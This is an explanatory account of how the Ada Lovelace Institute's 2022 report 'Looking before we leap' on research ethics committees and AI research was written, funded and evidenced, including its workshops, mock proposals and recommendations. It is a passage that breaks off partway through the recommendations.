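# How Mylene Petermann and her co-authors researched "Looking before we leap" (2022)

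## What is "Looking before we leap", and who produced it?

*Looking before we leap* is a report on how research ethics committees review research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. A research ethics committee (REC), usually called an institutional review board in the US, reviews proposed research for ethical problems and can approve it, reject it or require changes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, published the report on 13 December 2022. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the University of Exeter's Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. Mylene Petermann, Niccolò Tempini, Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, Kirstie Whitaker and Andrew Strait wrote the report. They concluded that RECs were poorly prepared for AI research but could handle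 it with more money, a wider membership and a broader remit.

### What a REC does

A researcher who wants to test a drug on patients or interview schoolchildren applies to a research ethics committee (REC) for ex ante review, meaning review before the research begins. Many RECs sort applications with a checklist of risk factors, such as vulnerable groups, deception, and sensitive data. If any of these apply, the full committee reads the application, while one or two members may be enough to approve a low-risk one. The reviewers weigh the risks the applicant describes, add any they think the applicant has missed, and may ask for changes. They normally do not look at the project again after approving it.

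Research ethics committees (RECs) mostly ask about the people who take part in a study, for instance whether they have given informed consent and whether the researcher will protect their privacy. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes these questions from research integrity and broader societal impacts. Research integrity means honest data and reproducible results, and checking it falls mainly to peer reviewers. Broader societal impacts are the effects of research on the environment and on people other than the participants, including effects from misuse of its results. RECs have traditionally not considered these impacts.

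This narrow focus comes from medicine. In 1947 the judges at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi medical experimenters included in their verdict ten principles for experiments on human beings, including voluntary consent. The World Medical Association adopted its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and the 1975 version gave independent committees the task of judging risk and benefit. In the USA, the Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute spent 40 years observing untreated syphilis in Black men. They deceived the men about the experiment and did not cure them even after a cure existed. That study and other scandals led a national commission to publish the Belmont Report in 1979, which set out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Congress had already passed the National Research Act in 1974, which required committee approval for research on human subjects that the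 federal health department funded. In 1991 regulations known as the Common Rule extended this requirement across federally funded research. British RECs began informally in the National Health Service around 1966, and most university RECs in the UK date from after 2000.

The people who drafted these codes assumed that researchers would deal directly with identifiable subjects. A doctor, for example, can explain a trial to a patient, who can refuse or drop out. Much AI research involves no such contact. One dataset that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, Flickr Faces HQ, holds 70,000 pictures of faces from a photo-sharing website, and any researcher may download it to train or test a model. The researchers have never contacted the people in the pictures and in many cases could not find them.

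### Why much AI research escapes review

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's summary, the Common Rule does not require review of privately funded research, research on publicly available data, or new analysis of data that others have already collected. Much AI research fits at least one of these descriptions. For example, a team may train a model on a benchmark dataset, a standard collection used to compare methods, that another team assembled from the public web years earlier. The rationale for the exemption is that such research does not intervene in anyone's body or life, so the risk must be small. Britain's rules are less definite. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, asks for ethics review of projects it funds if they involve human subjects, but people disagree about what counts as a human subject.

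The first of two good objections to the assumption of small risk concerns the people in the data. Some RECs do not require review if a team anonymises its data after collection, yet researchers have shown that combining anonymous records with other datasets can identify people. Harmless-looking data can also be used to infer sensitive information. For example, researchers at Facebook built a system to detect suicidal intent in users' posts, and the company could pass its results to the police.

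The other objection concerns people who are not in the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to studies in which researchers used facial recognition to guess people's sexual orientation or pick out members of China's Uighur minority. The images came from the internet, so the work did not count as research on human subjects, and the RECs involved did not ask what a government might do with it.

These cases contain two different failures, which "Looking before we leap" does not always distinguish. Sometimes a REC never sees a project because it is exempt, and sometimes a REC reviews a project but approves it because the committee considers only the risks to participants. Ending the exemptions would fix only the first problem.

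Kherroubi Garcia (2023) gave a newer example of the dispute over exemptions in a summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *Looking before we leap*. A non-profit healthcare provider had let its mental health supporters use AI to write replies faster. The founder said that the experiment was exempt from requiring users' informed consent, and a long public argument followed. Kherroubi Garcia considered RECs the bodies best equipped to handle such questions.

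### What the authors asked and what they concluded

The authors took AI research in its broadest sense, as research into software and systems that display intelligent behaviour. They covered university RECs and corporate RECs, which are companies' internal bodies for reviewing the ethics of their research. They set themselves four questions:

1. How do universities and companies organise their RECs, and what part do RECs play among the other bodies that shape research?
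2. Which moral principles, laws and other resources do RECs use, and how much do their reviews cover?
3. Which problems do RECs most often meet, or find most pressing, when they review AI and data science?
4. What could RECs and the wider research community change in order to deal with those problems?

The first two questions are descriptive, and the last is about what to recommend. The team answered them using published literature, workshops with 42 participants and eight interviews.

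The Ada Lovelace Institute lists six challenges. RECs lack resources, expertise and training. Traditional ethics principles are poorly suited to AI research. Principles made for AI research are still emerging, and RECs apply them unevenly. Decisions are less consistent when projects span several sites or involve both public and private partners. RECs also struggle with harms that appear only during or after the research, and corporate RECs are secretive. Three of the eight recommendations are for RECs: ask researchers for statements on broader societal impacts, review projects at several stages, such as data collection and publication, and recruit members from more disciplines and from affected groups. The report also recommends that research institutions create shared training hubs, and that corporate labs make their decisions more open and consult outsiders. The last three recommendations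 are for funders, conference organisers and policymakers, who should develop common principles, reward ethical reflection and pay for ethics review.

### The partners

The three partner organisations already had close ties. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with eight other bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute. Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had created the Turing in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and it added AI to its remit two years later. The University of Exeter, a partner of the Turing, founded its own institute in 2018, according to the partner notes in the PDF edition of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022).

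The Ada Lovelace Institute does policy research. In about 2022 it had 24 staff, with backgrounds ranging from law and philosophy to software engineering. The Turing and Exeter are research institutions with their own RECs, and "Looking before we leap" describes both institutions' review procedures in an appendix.

### The authors

The acknowledgements list Petermann and Strait under the Ada Lovelace Institute and Whitaker under the Alan Turing Institute, without job titles. Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022) reported that Strait was the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for research partnerships.

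Tempini was a senior lecturer in data studies at Exeter, where he helped lead a research theme on data ethics, governance and openness. He was also a Turing Fellow and had served on the Turing's REC since spring 2019, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's notes on the partners.

The acknowledgements list Kherroubi Garcia under Kairoi, a consultancy on AI ethics and research governance, but he founded Kairoi only in August 2022, four months before publication. At the time of the workshops he worked at the Turing. He has published two CVs that give this job different titles. In one, he was an "Ethics Research Assistant" from April 2020 to December 2021. In the other, he was "Research Ethics Governance Manager" from April 2020 to January 2022, managed the members and process of the Turing's REC, and gave every ethics application its first review. The CVs both include the same employer, starting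 date and much of the same work, including the design of a new review process for the committee.

So two of the five authors had worked with the same REC, one as a member and the other as its manager. That experience is useful for a report of this kind, but it also means the authors are not outside observers when they offer the Turing as an example of good practice, which they do more than once.

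### Who did what

The acknowledgements don't describe how the work was divided. Petermann's name comes first in the report, and the University of Exeter's repository entry for Petermann, Tempini and colleagues (2022), *Looking before we leap*, lists the names in the same order. The order is not alphabetical, so it may reflect how much each person contributed, but conventions differ between fields. Neither the report nor the repository entry names a project leader.

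Kherroubi Garcia's CV is the most specific record of any individual's work on the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). He states there that he helped to design two workshops, led breakout discussions and wrote a "dummy research project" as an example of an application to a REC. This was presumably one of the six mock proposals that the team wrote for a workshop and later published as case studies. The introduction to the case studies credits them to all three partner organisations, without naming who wrote each one, and lists Strait as the contact for questions. It is not known who searched the literature, who conducted the interviews or who drafted each chapter.

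### The grant and the funder

The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) funded the project with a £100,000 grant, according to the report's acknowledgements. The AHRC is one of the seven research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public funder of research. UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research* confirms that the money came from an AHRC research programme but does not give the amount, grant number or principal investigator. Exeter's repository entry lists the Alan Turing Institute as a second sponsor. That may refer to Tempini's fellowship or to staff time, since the acknowledgements mention no money from the Turing.

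The grant was part of a longer relationship between the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AHRC. The institute wrote in a briefing for prospective directors of a new AHRC programme that it had advised the council since 2019 on how to support AI ethics research. From 2020 to 2022, the institute supported JUST AI, a pilot network of researchers in the field. The AHRC also funded two of the institute's other projects, one with the BBC on recommendation systems and one with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics on AI and genomics.

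The council then chose the Institute as its partner for the new programme, Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem, and expected it to share in strategic decisions. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Edinburgh Professors to lead multidisciplinary AHRC Programme on AI* gives the programme's budget as £3.5 million, while Robotics & Innovation's *Major AI ethics programme launched in UK first* gives it as £8.5 million. *Looking before we leap* thanks one of the programme's two directors, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, among its participants and interviewees.

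None of this is a reason to doubt the findings, and "Looking before we leap" does ask UKRI, its funder's parent body, to help write new ethics principles and to support RECs financially. But it does make the report's early success less impressive. Before publication, UKRI announced that the AHRC had built the project's recommendations into the new programme. This is a weaker sign of influence than adoption by an unconnected organisation would be, because the AHRC had paid for the project and was taking advice from its own adviser.

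### From workshops to publication

The report came out 19 months after the workshops of May 2021, later than the team had hoped. Kherroubi Garcia's CV listed it as due in early 2022, under the title "Supporting AI Research Ethics Committees", and UKRI later expected it in June 2022, together with the case studies. No public explanation of the delay has appeared. The authors were evidently still writing after June, because a footnote cites a blog post of 8 August 2022 on the history of research ethics. Some of the literature in the report is therefore more recent than the workshop discussions.

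The report and the case studies both appeared in December 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute held an online event about them on 24 January 2023, according to an advertisement by Partnership on AI (2023), a non-profit coalition. Petermann, Kherroubi Garcia and Strait were among the speakers. The event page, Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?*, lists Petermann's affiliation as the University of Bristol.

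## How did the team collect its evidence?

The authors drew most of their account of university RECs from published literature, and much of their account of corporate RECs from workshops and interviews. Researchers have studied university committees for decades, but companies publish little about theirs.

### The literature review

The review covered RECs, research ethics, the broader societal impacts of AI, and data science, which the authors define as extracting useful knowledge from data by preparing it and looking for patterns with statistical methods. Kherroubi Garcia later called the review "extensive", and the report has 250 footnotes, though many cite the same works more than once. The authors don't call it a systematic review, in which researchers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance.

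Most of this literature is about academic RECs, as the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges, and much of it is not about AI. For the duties of a university REC, the authors cite Tinker and Coomber's 2004 survey of British committee members. For complaints about delays and inconsistent decisions, they cite Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of research on American committees. They also cite newer articles that are closer to AI, such as a 2021 paper by Ferretti and colleagues on ethics review of big data research. Several other papers they cite, by Gabrielle Samuel and colleagues, examine how researchers and REC members think about social media data and AI.

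There is much less on companies. The authors cite a 2016 law review article by Jackman and Kanerva on Facebook's review process, and Moss and Metcalf's 2020 study of how Silicon Valley companies manage ethics. Otherwise they mostly use news reports, such as a Reuters story about Google's extra checks on papers about sensitive topics, and companies' own statements, such as a DeepMind blog post on the release of its protein-folding system.

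The remaining footnotes cite research codes, regulations, universities' ethics policies, and computer science papers on biased or badly sourced datasets. These sources support different kinds of claims. A university's policy is good evidence of what its REC is supposed to do, but only a survey or observation can show what the committee does in practice. A news story about one harmful project doesn't show how common such projects are.

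### The workshops

The 42 participants in the May 2021 workshops came from public and private institutions that do AI and data science research. One workshop was on 12 May, according to Edinburgh Law School's notice *Dr Edward Dove gives Keynote on Emerging Challenges for University RECs* (2021). Dove, a lecturer in health law and regulation, spoke about the problems that AI and data science were creating for university RECs.

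The notice puts attendance at around 50. Organisers and speakers may account for the difference, or the figure may be imprecise (the notice also misnames one of the organisers as the "Ada Turing Institute"). "Looking before we leap" refers to "a series of workshops" without giving a number, and Kherroubi Garcia's CV mentions two.

The day's question was how universities and corporate labs could mitigate the risks of AI and data science research. According to Edinburgh Law School, the organisers also hoped to encourage labs and university departments in the UK and EU to adopt the best available review procedures. So this was partly a meeting of people who wanted to improve ethics review, which made it a sensible way to collect ideas for reform. It was a weaker way to find out whether the average REC is coping, since people who were content with their committee had less reason to come.

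UKRI describes the people consulted as members of academic and corporate ethics committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute's description also includes researchers who work on the ethics of AI and data science, so some participants may never have sat on a research ethics committee.

### The interviews

The eight interviewees were experts in research ethics and AI. At least some had developed ethics review procedures for companies, so the team could learn from them about processes that companies had not published.

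The acknowledgements list 38 participants and interviewees together, plus "several others" who chose to stay anonymous, without showing who gave an interview. The team consulted between 42 and 50 people, depending on how many of the eight interviewees also attended a workshop. Between four and 12 of those consulted are therefore anonymous.

The list, which includes Dove, doesn't give anyone's job, but other sources give some people's backgrounds. Dawn Bloxwich spoke for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, at the Ada Lovelace Institute's event on the report. Lauri Kanerva co-wrote the article on Facebook's review process. Brent Mittelstadt, Effy Vayena and Josh Cowls had all published on ethical principles for AI.

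The literature and the discussions overlap. Dove, Kanerva, Mittelstadt, Vayena and Cowls all wrote works cited in the footnotes, so when a participant's remark matches a published argument, both may come from the same person. Dove and Will Hawkins, another participant, were two of the report's three reviewers. The third was Samuel, whose papers the authors cite often.

### The presentations by four organisations

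At the workshops, four UK organisations explained how they ran their ethics reviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute summarises three of the presentations in an appendix, including those by its partners, the Turing and Exeter. It doesn't name the fourth organisation.

The Turing presented a plan for continuous review, in which researchers would start talking to the REC while designing a project, rather than after applying for funding, and continue through publication and maintenance. It took the idea from DevOps, a way of making software in which teams plan, build, release and maintain a program in a continuous cycle, using feedback from each stage in the next.

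Under this plan, researchers would keep the project's documents up to date and reviewers would return to them several times, such as when the researchers gained access to open data, during the analysis and at publication. The Turing gives the example of synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate a real dataset. A REC can't know the risks of publishing such data before it exists. The plan would need a lot of staff, though. The Turing would have to find a pool of practising researchers to act as reviewers, employ permanent specialists, and give someone the authority to turn down projects that already had funding.

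Seven weeks after the May workshop, Whitaker, one of the report's authors, gave a public talk about the approach at Exeter, titled *Continuous Integration for Ethical, Collaborative Data Science* (2021). According to the appendix, the Turing was still working on the change when the authors wrote the report. In an earlier chapter, however, they write that the Turing "developed" a system with reviews at various stages, which suggests that it was already running.

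The SAIL (Secure Anonymised Information Linkage) Databank holds more than 30 billion records, mainly from Wales, for research on health and public services. The authors chose it as an example of good practice because members of the public help to decide who may use the data. A researcher first works out with a SAIL analyst which data the project needs, then applies to an Information Governance Review Panel. The panel includes members of the public and representatives of bodies such as Public Health Wales, the Welsh government and the British Medical Association. It considers whether the project would add to knowledge and improve health, wellbeing or services, and whether the results could expose individuals or small groups. It can approve the application, reject it or recommend changes.

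SAIL also has safeguards that don't depend on the panel's foresight. Organisations that supply data split it in two. The demographic details go to an NHS body, which gives each person an anonymous code, and everything else goes straight to SAIL. Researchers work in a virtual environment and can't take data out, and SAIL staff check any results before publication.

The panel is not quite a REC, because it controls access to one databank, and for some government data SAIL also expects a project to have had a formal ethics review. The example shows that lay members, who are not professionals in the field under review, can help judge data-heavy projects. But they are supported by specialist staff and strict technical controls, and an ordinary university REC is unlikely to have either.

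Exeter has a central University Ethics Committee and 11 devolved RECs, which work at college or discipline level. The devolved RECs report to the central committee, which answers to the university's governing council. An independent council member also oversees the system. All the committees use the same framework, which Exeter developed in 2013 and revised in 2019–20 with researchers from every discipline.

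Exeter seems to have been the most open about its difficulties in the presentations. The university listed a lack of specialist knowledge of AI and data science among its problems. Its framework allowed for an advisory group of specialists, but Exeter had not worked out how to keep the group independent of the researchers whose work it reviewed. In the meantime, the university relied mainly on guidance from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, to deal with the risks of AI research. That guidance is unlikely to help a REC decide, for example, whether the people in a dataset should have had a chance to refuse.

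### The mock proposals

The six mock proposals, the fictional applications that the team wrote for a workshop, follow a template from The Turing Way, an open-source handbook on data science that the Turing publishes. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists its five parts on an online form where readers can record their responses:

1. Project description: the purpose of the research, its intended benefits and how it fits the university's aims.
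2. Data and methodology: the type, amount and source of the data, and what the researchers will do with it.
3. Consent: what participants will know before they agree or, if the data already exists, whether people consented to its collection and reuse.
4. Privacy and security: whether anyone could identify people in the data, for instance by combining it with public datasets, and how the researchers will protect it.
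5. Further societal consequences: possible harm to the researchers themselves, environmental damage, new imbalances of power and misuse of the technology, along with any benefits that might outweigh these.

The last part of the template already does some of what the report recommends, so an exercise with this template could not show how a REC behaves under its usual, narrower rules.

The six proposals are "Chemical misuse", about how false health claims for the industrial chemical sodium chlorite spread online; "Synthetic iodide data", about generating artificial data on iodide in seawater; "Spiking Neural Networks", about controlling a robotic hand with signals from human muscles; "Tattoo ID to map gangs"; "Emotion recognition", about a game to help autistic people recognise emotions; and "VPN app", about recording participants' online activity to study social media algorithms.

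The projects differ in how the researchers relate to the people they study. The robotic hand, the game and the VPN app all involve volunteers who give consent. The chemical and tattoo projects use material from people who would probably never hear of the research. The iodide project uses no data about people, so a traditional REC might never see it, but the applicants themselves raise concerns about the energy that large models consume and the difficulty of reproducing results that depend on a company's private data. In "VPN app", the researchers apply only after they have designed the app, and one discussion point is whether the REC should have seen the project sooner.

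The team used fictional proposals to avoid exposing any real project and its researchers to "undue scrutiny". The Ada Lovelace Institute admits that this made the proposals less scientifically feasible, and the authors ask readers to look past the precise methods and the tone. That is reasonable for a discussion exercise, but in a real review the methods matter. One suggested criticism of the iodide proposal is that its methodology is vague, and a reader can't tell whether the team included that flaw deliberately or had no real study to describe. In the PDF edition of the report, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the proposals "fictional but representative" but gives no evidence of how typical they are.

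A reader of a case study plays the part of a REC member. The general instructions are to consider what harm the project could do to participants and others, how to reduce it, and what else the committee needs to find out and from whom. The reader should turn to an appendix with prompts for each proposal only after that. There is no right answer, and the authors don't report how the workshop participants judged any of the six proposals. The proposals were therefore material for discussion, not an experiment to compare different committees' decisions.

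### "Tattoo ID to map gangs"

The applicants in this proposal want to train an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to recognise the tattoos of London gangs. The model would use a photograph of a person's tattoo to predict which gang, if any, they belong to. The police would use the prediction to judge whether a suspect had links to organised crime, and prisons would use it to avoid housing members of rival gangs together. Police officers already compare tattoos by hand, which one officer said can take more than 14 hours per suspect. The Metropolitan Police is sponsoring the project.

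The training data would come from TATDAT, a database that the police and the prison service have kept since 2009. It holds over 1.3 million photographs that officers took during arrests, surveillance operations and interviews with new prisoners. A code links all the pictures of one person's tattoos, including any changes over the years. The only other information is a gang label entered by the officer responsible for the photograph.

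The applicants call this "non-personal data". They have left out tattoos on faces, and the records contain no names, so they see no need for further anonymisation. On consent, they say that officers collected the pictures lawfully and that the project would only help the police do a lawful job faster. A REC that accepted this description without questioning it could easily treat the project as low-risk.

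A reviewer can use the Ada Lovelace Institute's prompts to test these claims. One is whether someone could identify people from their tattoos alone, or by cross-referencing the pictures with other databases. This seems possible from the applicants' own account, because tattoos can be distinctive and the code links all of one person's tattoos. Another is whether officers told people during arrests or prison interviews that the pictures would train an AI model. People whom the police photographed secretly from a distance can't have agreed to anything. The reviewer would also consider whether other government agencies could obtain the data later.

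The most serious problem is probably provenance, meaning where the data came from and how. The prompts direct the reviewer to how reliable the sources are, whether tattoos really reveal a person's gang, and how anyone would check the labels. The applicants admit that the labels depend entirely on officers' judgement and that they can't contest them. A model trained on these labels will predict what an officer would have written, not whether someone belongs to a gang. If officers then rely on its predictions to label new photographs, its mistakes will also enter the database.

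The applicants discuss misclassification. If the model wrongly links someone to a gang, that person could face a harsher sentence or more police attention. If it misses a real link, a prisoner could end up among rivals. Many of the people at risk would be future suspects and prisoners whose pictures are not in the training data, so a REC that considered only the people in the dataset would overlook them. The applicants propose to label every prediction with a warning that the model is not 100% accurate, and to leave the decision to a human. But an officer couldn't learn from this warning how often the model is wrong, or with which tattoos. The applicants themselves mention that barbed wire may be a gang sign on one person and decoration on another.

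The applicants also plan live trials comparing the model's predictions with the actual affiliations of new prisoners and people under arrest. They offer this as a safeguard, but it would be an experiment on people in custody. Neither their section on consent nor the prompts mention it, but a careful reviewer ought to raise it anyway.

The applicants share the concern about racial bias in policing but propose no specific measure against it. The prompts mention possible racial profiling and direct the reviewer to unjust assumptions that might shape the analysis. For example, if officers are quicker to read a tattoo as a gang sign when its owner is Black, the model will learn to do something similar from their labels. The applicants treat the absence of demographic information as a privacy advantage, but without it they could not check whether the model wrongly links people from one ethnic group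 to gangs more often than people from others.

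## How did the team get from its evidence to its findings?

The authors credit the workshops with uncovering the challenges that RECs face. In fact much of the argument comes from published studies, which they cite alongside participants' remarks, often in the same paragraph. The balance differs from one challenge to the next:

| Challenge | What participants reported | What published studies add |
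|---|---|---|
| 1. Resources, expertise and training | Too little time, money and recognition; gaps in skills | Delays, uneven judgements of risk, little training |
| 2. Traditional principles | Trouble applying consent to large or reused datasets | Most of the argument: medical codes assume a researcher who knows the subject |
| 3. Principles for AI research | Confusion about which principles apply | Most of the argument: many sets of principles, few of them about research |
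| 4. Multi-site and public-private projects | Uncertainty about data from several countries; concern about who benefits | Different decisions on similar projects; duplicate reviews |
| 5. Harms during and after research | Most of the list, including data labellers' conditions and energy use | Evidence that the harms are real, but less about how RECs treat them |

### Overstretched committees and inconsistent decisions

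The two kinds of evidence match most closely on workload. Participants described RECs as short of money and staff, and several said that reviewers lack the time or the right range of skills for a full review. Members are usually unpaid for work that several participants called "thankless", and the few people with suitable expertise risk getting too many applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute also cites articles on ethics review from as early as 2000, so the problem is much older than the current interest in AI.

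The evidence of inconsistent decisions is also good. Silberman and Kahn's 2011 survey of research on American committees found that some approved a project without restrictions while others heavily restricted or rejected a similar one. In a 2018 study by Hibbin, Samuel and Derrick, REC members disagreed about whether researchers need consent to use social media data, partly because some members had more experience of such research than others.

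Neither problem is specific to AI. For evidence that AI and data science make them worse, *Looking before we leap* relies on an article that it attributes to "Dove et al". For that article, *Expert perspectives on ethics review of international data-intensive research* (2018), Dove and Garattini interviewed 25 experts from 17 countries, for an average of 57 minutes each. The interviewees complained of all five weaknesses that the Ada Lovelace Institute lists: poor understanding of data-intensive research, inconsistent and badly reasoned decisions, box-ticking, duplicate reviews, and too little communication between committees. But the interviews were about life-sciences research, such as genomics, in which teams in several countries share data, and not about AI. Dove and Garattini also didn't compare these projects with less data-intensive ones. Their article therefore supports a narrower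 claim, that experts find ethics review of international data projects slow and uneven. They also warn that people with a story to tell were more likely to take part, and that the findings don't generalise.

Their interviewees disagreed about whether local differences are a fault. One in Ghana thought a local committee would be better at spotting ethical issues because it is closer to the research participants, though she admitted this was untested. One in the Netherlands wanted to see evidence before accepting local differences as a reason for less efficient review. If the interviewee in Ghana is right, two RECs can have good reasons for reaching different decisions on similar projects.

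### What researchers expect from a REC

*Looking before we leap* draws heavily on one interview study for researchers' views of ethics review. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use in Artificial Intelligence Health Research*, interviewed 18 researchers in the UK and Canada who use AI to study population health. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the study for the finding that researchers see research ethics as a matter of procedure, and the ethics of societal impact as less formal and "fuzzy". This is a fair use of the study, although "fuzzy" was one interviewee's word, which Samuel and her colleagues took as a clear statement of something many of the others had implied.

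The authors also use the study as evidence that some RECs concentrate on data governance, such as privacy and secure storage. The study supports this point less strongly, because no REC members took part in that role and the evidence is what applicants remembered. Only two interviewees said that a REC had asked for information about their AI software. More importantly, many of the 18 interviewees didn't mind that committees lacked expertise in AI. One argued that an ethics board rarely needs to worry about the difference between two algorithms unless someone will use them to make decisions, which the interviewee thought was probably outside a REC's remit anyway. "Looking before we leap" treats the same lack of expertise as a serious weakness and does not mention that many interviewees were unconcerned. A minority shared the authors' worry, including one who said that committees may approve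 AI studies with less scrutiny than conventional ones because they don't understand the techniques.

The interviewees worried much more about what happens when hospitals or governments use AI, and many wanted some form of oversight. One suggested that an outside body validate models. Samuel and colleagues left open whether RECs could or should do this job. So the study supports the claim that there is a gap in oversight, but the argument that RECs should fill it is the Ada Lovelace Institute's own.

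Under Challenge 3, the authors repeat the point about data governance and cite a second article, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2021), *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*. Its description of the interviewees matches the first article's in every detail, including 14 men out of 18 and the same 14 universities, nine in the UK and five in Canada. The two articles almost certainly use the same interviews, so the second citation adds little independent support.

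### The missing principles for AI research

Challenge 3 relies mostly on the literature. Several participants said they found it hard to judge which existing principles were relevant to AI research, and many described confusion among RECs about whether newer AI principles should supplement the medical ones. Participants also named further principles, such as equality and environmental sustainability, and the authors take this variety as a sign that there is no consensus. That is weak evidence, since people discussing principles will usually name several without disagreeing about any of them.

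The published evidence is better. More than 80 initiatives had issued AI ethics principles by 2021, according to Samuel and colleagues. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2019 comparison by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena to show that even common terms, such as fairness and transparency, mean different things in different documents. It adds that most of these principles are for people who build and use AI systems. The principles give a research ethics committee little help with a research proposal.

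In a 2019 work cited in "Looking before we leap", Mittelstadt argued that medical ethics works because doctors share aims, owe duties to their patients, and face legal and professional penalties, and that AI developers have no equivalent. If he is right, the new international principles that the authors propose in Recommendation 6, and call "Belmont 2.0", would not be enough without a way to enforce them. The authors concede that standard principles are "not a silver bullet", but they say more about who should write them than about what would make researchers follow them.

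### Data labellers and energy use

Participants contributed more to Challenge 5. They pointed out that AI research depends on data labellers, people who tag images or text for models to learn from, often for small payments on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some participants said it was unclear whether RECs count these workers as human subjects. Participants also raised large models' energy use. They suggested that a REC could consider whether a project's aims justify the computing involved, and whether the researchers have chosen the most efficient way to train their model.

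For both issues, the authors cite research showing that the harm is real, such as Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper on Mechanical Turk and a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues on the energy use of language models. They cite no survey of how often RECs ask about either issue, so the claim that most committees ignore energy use and don't routinely consider labellers' wellbeing depends on the participants. REC members are reliable sources on what their own committees ask, but may know little about others. The authors do mention exceptions, such as Northwestern University's review board, which has published guidelines for academics who hire workers on Mechanical Turk.

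### The figures from Stanford

"Looking before we leap" never states how many participants held a particular view. It uses "some", "several" or "many", so a reader can't tell whether a concern came from four people or from most participants. The most precise figures in the recommendations come from outside the project, from a pilot of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review.

An AI institute at Stanford releases grant money only after the researchers complete this review. They write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. At least two academics, one from outside the project's field, read the proposal and give written feedback. The panel then either passes the project or requires the researchers to respond.

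The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that a pilot study of 41 submissions found that 58% of submitters felt the review had influenced their project's design, and that all of them would submit again. This wording, which partly quotes the study's abstract, makes the survey sound larger than it was. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, sent the survey only to the lead researchers on 35 small "seed" grants, and researchers from 23 of those projects replied. The survey left out the six large grants, although the panel had required a further response from every one of them. While all respondents would submit again, 37% of those whose projects passed without a further response would do so only if they had to.

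Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers. Four named a concrete change they had made, and for two of them the change was significant. One engineer's team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application. Six others expected an effect later, and five saw none. The remaining researcher said the review might have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data collection, which had already finished.

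The study had no baseline, so it can't show how much the researchers would have thought about ethics anyway. A few had applied for the grant because of the review. The panel's comments are better evidence, because they don't depend on researchers' opinions of the process. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This shows that a second reader often finds new issues, but it doesn't show that the process prevented any harm.

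### Should a REC reject research over its societal impact?

The participants had a major disagreement about whether research ethics committees (RECs) should weigh the possible effects of research on society in their decisions. Some thought that research institutions should not decide which research is appropriate on that basis, and feared that researchers would come to see RECs as police for problems that had not happened yet. They preferred a softer rule, under which researchers must write an impact statement but the REC does not have to judge its content. Others expected the statements to reveal clear cases in which the risk was too great, and wanted RECs to take this into account in their final decisions.

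Recommendation 1 requires the statement but lists rejection among its "open questions", so a REC could comply by collecting statements and filing them. Elsewhere, though, the authors argue that RECs should evaluate societal impact. Whether a REC can reject research matters in the cases they use to show why reform is needed. If researchers who predict sexual orientation from photographs had admitted in a statement that a hostile government could misuse their work, the admission alone would have protected no one. But a committee with a broad power of refusal could also block a study meant to expose such a danger.

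The Stanford panel falls between the two positions. It can recommend that the institute refuse a grant, but only as a last resort, and the institute makes the final decision. In the first year the panel eventually supported all 41 projects. Its experience is a good argument against statements that nobody has to assess. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers changed the instructions to require a plan for reducing it. Researchers on a project to detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of discussion, which the softer rule would not have required, they agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project.

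American law may also limit the choice. According to Bernstein and colleagues, under federal rules review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of research. A US university that wants to refuse projects on these grounds would probably need a separate body, as Stanford has.

### From diagnosis to recommendations

Recommendation 8, which calls for more money for ethics review, follows most directly from the evidence. If unpaid members lack time, paying for their time should help. Most of the other recommendations respond to real problems without evidence that the remedies work. For example, the authors recommend case studies for training because workshop participants found them useful, but that opinion doesn't measure what anyone learned.

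Many of the remedies come from *Ethics review of big data research* by Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021). *Looking before we leap* cites this article in 12 footnotes, eight of them in the recommendations chapter, on subjects ranging from specialist sub-committees to members of the public on RECs. BMC Medical Ethics published the article as a "Debate" piece, so it is best read as a reasoned case for reform by 16 specialists. It can support the claim that a proposal is sensible, but it doesn't show that RECs which adopted the proposal did better. Its authors include Dove, Samuel and Vayena, so it is not fully independent of the project either.

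Recommendation 2, on multi-stage review, is based on a sound diagnosis, but its remedy is untested. Other work supports the diagnosis that ex ante review misses risks that appear only once researchers have data or results. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (2020), an analysis of documents on the subject, notes that leaks of personal data are hard to foresee before collection begins. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019), Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argued that advance approval had become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and that a later review should complement it.

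It follows that someone should look at some projects again. It does not follow that a REC should do so, or at which stages. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes four:

1. While designing the project, the researchers assess its possible societal impacts.
2. During development, the REC carries out its usual review, perhaps with help from a specialist data ethics board.
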